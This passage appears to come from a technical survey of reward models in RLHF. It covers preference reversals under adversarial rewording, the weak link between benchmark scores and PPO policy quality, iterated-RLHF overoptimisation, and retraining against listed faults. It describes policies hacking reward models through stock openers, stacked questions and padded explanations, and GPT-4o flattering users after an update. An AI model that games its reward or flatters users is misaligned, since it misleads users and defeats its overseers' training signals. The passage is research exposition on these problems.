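| Beaver, 7B | HH-RLHF | 53.0 | 53.2 | 76.0 |
| | TruthfulQA | 14.4 | 60.0 | 99.4 |
| Poisoned model, 7B | HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 30.7 | 26.6 |
| | TruthfulQA | 63.6 | 27.7 | 23.9 |

The larger Skywork model ranked only about 37% of the HH-RLHF pairs correctly both before and after the attempts at rewording.

The researchers searched for changes that would reverse each preference, so these figures show how often such a change could be found, not how often the models make errors in everyday use. Some of the added text might also affect human readers, so it is less certain that their preferences would have stayed the same. The TruthfulQA figures need particular caution because they cover only the 28% of pairs that the Skywork models first ranked correctly. They also rely on an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer to decide which generated answers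 count as wrong, and such a measure can give a low score to a true answer in different words.

The HH-RLHF results are more informative, and they show no simple link between broad accuracy and stability. In this study, the larger Skywork model scored 87.0% on RewardBench 2 and the poisoned model scored 41.8%, yet the poisoned model's correct rankings were harder to reverse. The comparison is rough because each model started from a different set of correctly ranked pairs. Still, training Skywork-Reward-V2 on a wide range of data did not remove its dependence on wording. The same model scored 92.8% on RM-Bench, but that benchmark varies style in a few fixed ways and does not involve a search for a model's weak points.

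*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also tried to correct the reversals without retraining the reward model. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, and learned a small adjustment to the reward from those features. For the larger Skywork model on held-out HH-RLHF pairs, the adjustment restored the correct order in 81.3% of cases reversed by added text, but in only 20.5% of those reversed by rewording. It left about 94% to 96% of the unaltered pairs correctly ranked. When the added text came from templates not used to learn the adjustment, the recovery rate fell to 68.7%.

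## Whether a broader reward model produces a better policy

Skywork-Reward-V2's gains were in ranking answers that other models had already written. As part of their comparison of datasets and training methods, Ivison and colleagues tested whether training a policy with a reward model fitted to more datasets leads to better answers, and found little or no benefit.

### Four reward models and one policy

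They pooled six datasets: 60,908 pairs each from UltraFeedback, StackExchange, HH-RLHF and Nectar, all of HelpSteer, and the small maths dataset PRM800k. The mixture had about 260,000 pairs, more than four times as many as UltraFeedback alone. They trained 13- and 70-billion-parameter reward models on the mixture and on UltraFeedback, then used each one to train the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 policy with PPO on UltraFeedback's prompts.

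They also tested the reward models without training the policy, using best-of-16 sampling from the same set of answers for every reward model. In the table, GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and the best-of-16 column covers only benchmarks that need long answers.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | All benchmarks after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
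| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

At 13 billion parameters, the mixture raised the RewardBench score by 18.8 points and the best-of-16 score by 1.4, but the PPO policy scored 0.6 points lower. At 70 billion, the mixture barely changed the RewardBench score and lowered both the best-of-16 and PPO averages. The policy trained against the 70-billion-parameter mixture model was the best of the four at chat, by almost five points on AlpacaEval 2, but it was 6.5 points worse at maths than the policy trained against the other 70-billion-parameter reward model.

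The two direct tests also ranked the models differently. The smaller mixed-data model scored highest on RewardBench, while both larger models did better on best-of-16. Ivison and colleagues suspect that noisy StackExchange pairs hurt the larger mixed-data model, which has more capacity to fit them. Most of that model's shortfall on RewardBench was in the reasoning category, which is mainly code.

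Differences of a point or less between single PPO runs are too small to show that the mixture made the policy worse, but they do show that a very large gain on RewardBench can come with no visible improvement in the policy. The effect of reward model size is harder to determine because the runs with 70-billion-parameter reward models also used a weaker KL penalty (0.0325 instead of 0.05).

The choice of prompts may have favoured the narrower reward models. PPO used prompts from UltraFeedback, which supplied all of the narrower models' training data but only 23% of the broader models' mixture. Ivison and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with the same number of prompts but a larger share of maths and coding. All four policies got slightly worse overall, but the two trained against the broader reward models lost more (0.7 points each, against 0.3 and 0.4 for the others) and so fell further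 behind. In a run with a Llama 3 8B policy and a 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, the new prompts lowered the overall score from 65.8 to 58.9, mostly because reasoning fell from 60.8 to 40.6.

PPO worked better with more closely targeted prompts. When it used GSM8K's own training questions, the 70-billion-parameter reward models produced large gains, with the best policy rising from 46% to 62% on the test questions. However, the 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model gave worse results on GSM8K with any prompts other than UltraFeedback's. The size of the reward model seems to have mattered more here than the variety of its data.

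An overall average can also hide overoptimisation. When Ivison and colleagues kept training past the usual stopping point, AlpacaEval scores kept rising while scores fell on GSM8K and on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions.

### High-scoring reward models that trained worse policies

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of the same kind. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

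They then ran PPO with each of 17 reward models, starting from the supervised version of Tulu 3 8B and using prompts from the Tulu 3 preference data. The reward models were trained on that data (about 270,000 pairs), on a Skywork collection of 80,000 pairs, or on both. Three of them were trained on deliberately reversed labels to show what a bad reward model does. The table averages the published scores within each group. The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of benchmarks, so they can't be compared with each other.

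| Reward model starts from | Preference data | Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | Tulu and Skywork | 3 | 67.1 | 52.6 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 | Tulu only | 6 | 57.4 | 51.6 | 60.1 |
| Tulu 3 | Skywork only | 2 | 66.2 | 49.6 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu, with or without Skywork | 3 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Tulu 3 | Reversed labels | 3 | 23.3 | 36.8 | 49.5 |

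The starting policy scored 54.1 on the PPO benchmarks, and a DPO policy trained on the Tulu preference data scored 60.3.

The first two rows compare a broader reward model with a narrower one. Adding the Skywork data raised the benchmark score by almost ten points and left the PPO result unchanged. The groups also differ in training settings, but three reward models share the same starting model, learning rate and number of passes over the data. The one trained on both datasets scored 67.9 on the benchmark, and its policy scored 60.4. The two trained on Tulu data alone scored 60.0 and 59.1, and their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. The best policy (60.7) came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark.

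Below a certain score, the benchmark did predict PPO results. The reward models trained on reversed labels scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 on it, and their policies scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0 respectively. A developer could therefore use the benchmark to reject a bad reward model, but not to choose between decent ones.

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest scores on the new benchmark and performed best in best-of-16 sampling, yet they produced poor policies. The highest-scoring one, at 72.9, produced a policy only 0.4 points above the starting model. RewardBench and RM-Bench also rated these three above the other 14, so the mismatch between scores and policy quality is not specific to the new benchmark. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap.

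Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B descend from the same pretrained model, so a difference in later training alone was enough to matter here. Why lineage matters is unclear. In a separate test on answers from eight models, reward models slightly favoured answers written by the model they were built on. A Llama-based reward model may therefore push a Tulu policy towards answers that resemble Llama's instead of towards better ones, but the experiments do not test this.

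The reward models trained only on Skywork data had a different mismatch: their training prompts were unlike the ones PPO used. They also did poorly at best-of-16, so their weakness was not specific to PPO. Adding the Tulu data brought the PPO score back to 60. Broader data can therefore help a policy when it adds prompts like those the policy will train on.

These conclusions rest on one policy and five mismatched reward models. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each set of PPO runs. If a broader reward model mainly delays the point at which answers get worse, comparing the best checkpoints could miss most of that benefit.

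### Why ranking accuracy and training results can differ

Across 113 reward models, the average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average best-of-16 score. The two tasks are similar because in both, the reward model chooses from a short list of answers, and its choices do not change the model that wrote them. Picking the best of 16 also limits the KL divergence from the starting policy to 1.8 nats. PPO can move the policy much further, to answers unlike any in the benchmark.

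A reward model can also rank the policy's answers correctly and still improve the policy slowly. Malik and colleagues cite *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that results depend on both the reward model's accuracy and how much its scores vary across the policy's answers to the same prompt.

The effect is easiest to see in a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number θ for each possible answer, where a higher number makes the answer likelier. Let J be the average reward under the current policy. The slope of J with respect to the number for answer y is

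$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - J\bigr)$$

Training changes an answer's probability only to the extent that its reward differs from the average. For a small step of size η along this slope, the average reward rises by about

$$\eta \sum_y \pi(y)^2 \bigl(r(y) - J\bigr)^2 \;\le\; \eta\,\mathrm{Var}(r)$$

If all the likely answers get nearly the same score, the variance is close to zero and the policy barely improves, even if the scores rank every answer correctly.

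Suppose a policy gives four answers with equal probability, and their true qualities are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Reward model P ranks all four correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. Reward model Q misranks the middle two but spreads its scores widely. The last two columns show each answer's probability after one step with η = 1.

| Answer | True quality | Score from P | Score from Q | Probability after training on P | Probability after training on Q |
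|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.03 | 3 | 25.1% | 35.0% |
| B | 2 | 0.02 | 1 | 25.0% | 21.2% |
| C | 1 | 0.01 | 2 | 25.0% | 27.3% |
| D | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 24.9% | 16.5% |

P ranks all six pairs correctly and Q ranks five, so P would score higher on a benchmark. But average true quality rises from 1.50 to only 1.503 with P, and to 1.75 with Q.

With a KL penalty, more training would not fully make up the difference. At a penalty strength of 0.1, the best possible policy for P has an average quality of 1.62, because larger changes would increase the penalty more than the reward. The best policy for Q gives answer A almost every time.

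In this example, multiplying P's scores by 100 would solve the problem, and some training methods rescale scores within each group of answers. But rescaling also magnifies the reward model's errors, so it helps less when small differences in score are mostly noise. A wide spread can also do harm, since a policy will quickly learn to pad its answers if the reward model strongly favours padding.

### Pooling data from successive rounds

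Experiments with repeated rounds of data collection offer better evidence that broad data helps. In iterated RLHF, developers repeatedly collect preferences on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four such rounds with a synthetic gold model.

The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. Each round added preferences for 1,000 prompts. Wolf and colleagues compared training the reward model on only the latest round, on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, and on all the accumulated data. They ran almost every configuration with eight random seeds.

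Training on all the data gave the highest gold scores and the least overoptimisation, especially between 50 and 200 nats from the starting policy. After the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance with all three ways of using the data.

The comparison also suggests that pooling helped mostly by providing more pairs, rather than by mixing answers written by different versions of the policy. The fixed-size sample covered as many rounds as the full pool but did only slightly better than the latest round alone. More pairs may matter unusually much at this scale, since Gao and colleagues' reward models were still close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

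Combining the reward models was less effective than pooling the data. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging either the scores from all rounds or the models' weights was no better than using the latest reward model. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did almost as well as pooling the data.

These gains also depended on which policy each round of training started from. Restarting from the original supervised policy worked best. When each round continued from the previous policy, an overoptimised policy did not recover, even though the reward model was trained on newer data.

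Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every configuration, and most of the methods improved little after the third. Within each round, the distribution of the reward model's scores first moved closer to the distribution of gold scores, then away from it as the policy drifted further. New data corrected the reward model on answers similar to those in the data, but the policy could still learn to produce answers unlike them.

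The experiment does not test what happens when developers pool unrelated datasets. One gold model supplied every label and all the prompts came from one collection, so the labels from different rounds never conflicted over which answer was better.

### Retraining a reward model against known faults

If a developer knows which faults a policy has exploited, adding preference pairs that penalise those faults should be more efficient than adding data at random. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues tried this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026), using a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that writes a counsellor's replies to patients.

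The original reward model was trained on about 30,000 preferences based on clinical psychologists' annotations. Training the policy against it raised the reward score throughout, but the policy's score on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated counselling conversations rated from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. Scores from two other judge models also peaked and then fell. By the end, about 60% of replies to new prompts began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start.

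In another training run by Baldo and colleagues, a second language model read samples of the policy's replies every five steps and described recurring faults that the reward model seemed to reward. A judge model then subtracted points from replies that showed those faults. The run ended with a MindEval score of 3.80 and produced a list of 20 faults, including asking several questions in one reply and explaining at length why an exercise works.

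The researchers used that list to build about 15,000 new preference pairs. In each pair, the preferred reply had none of the listed faults and scored in the top quarter on the original reward model, while the rejected reply to the same prompt had at least one of the faults. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the test set was 78.6%, almost the same as the original model's 78.5%.

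As before, a new policy trained against this reward model improved on MindEval and then got worse, while its reward score kept rising. Applying penalties during training again gave better results than using the reward model alone.

With the new reward model, the penalty-writing model listed 15 faults, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the first 20. Some were new, such as one- or two-word sign-offs ("Night."). But at least six of the 15 closely match earlier ones, and "Stacked multi-part questions" appears in both lists. The new pairs therefore did not fully remove some of the faults they targeted.

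The lists of faults may also vary for reasons unrelated to retraining. In a separate run with the original reward model, where the policy held longer conversations, the faults only partly matched the first list. Without repeated runs under identical conditions, it is hard to tell how many of the new faults came from correcting the old ones.

The way Baldo and colleagues built the pairs may also have limited the benefit. The original reward model helped choose the preferred replies, so they could contain any unlisted fault that it rewarded. Wolf and colleagues had the gold model label every new pair directly, and they repeated the correction over several rounds. Baldo and colleagues retrained once, on one task with private data. Their result shows that adding a large, targeted set of pairs can fail to stop overoptimisation, but it doesn't show that further rounds with new human labels would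 also fail.

### A user-feedback signal in GPT-4o

A developer can also broaden the reward by adding a different kind of signal. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more flattering, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

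Those ratings are useful because a thumbs-down often means that an answer went wrong. But users can also prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The weight given to a user-feedback reward can change which answer scores higher. In an invented example, the main reward gives a candid answer 2 points and a flattering one 1, while the user-feedback reward gives the candid answer 0 and the flattering one 3. If the user-feedback reward is multiplied by 0.2 and added to the main reward, the candid answer scores 2.0 and the flattering one 1.6. With a weight of 0.5, the candid answer still scores 2.0, but the flattering one scores 2.5.

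The update combined several changes, so OpenAI's account does not establish how much the user ratings alone contributed. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before release, and users who tried the new version in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery.
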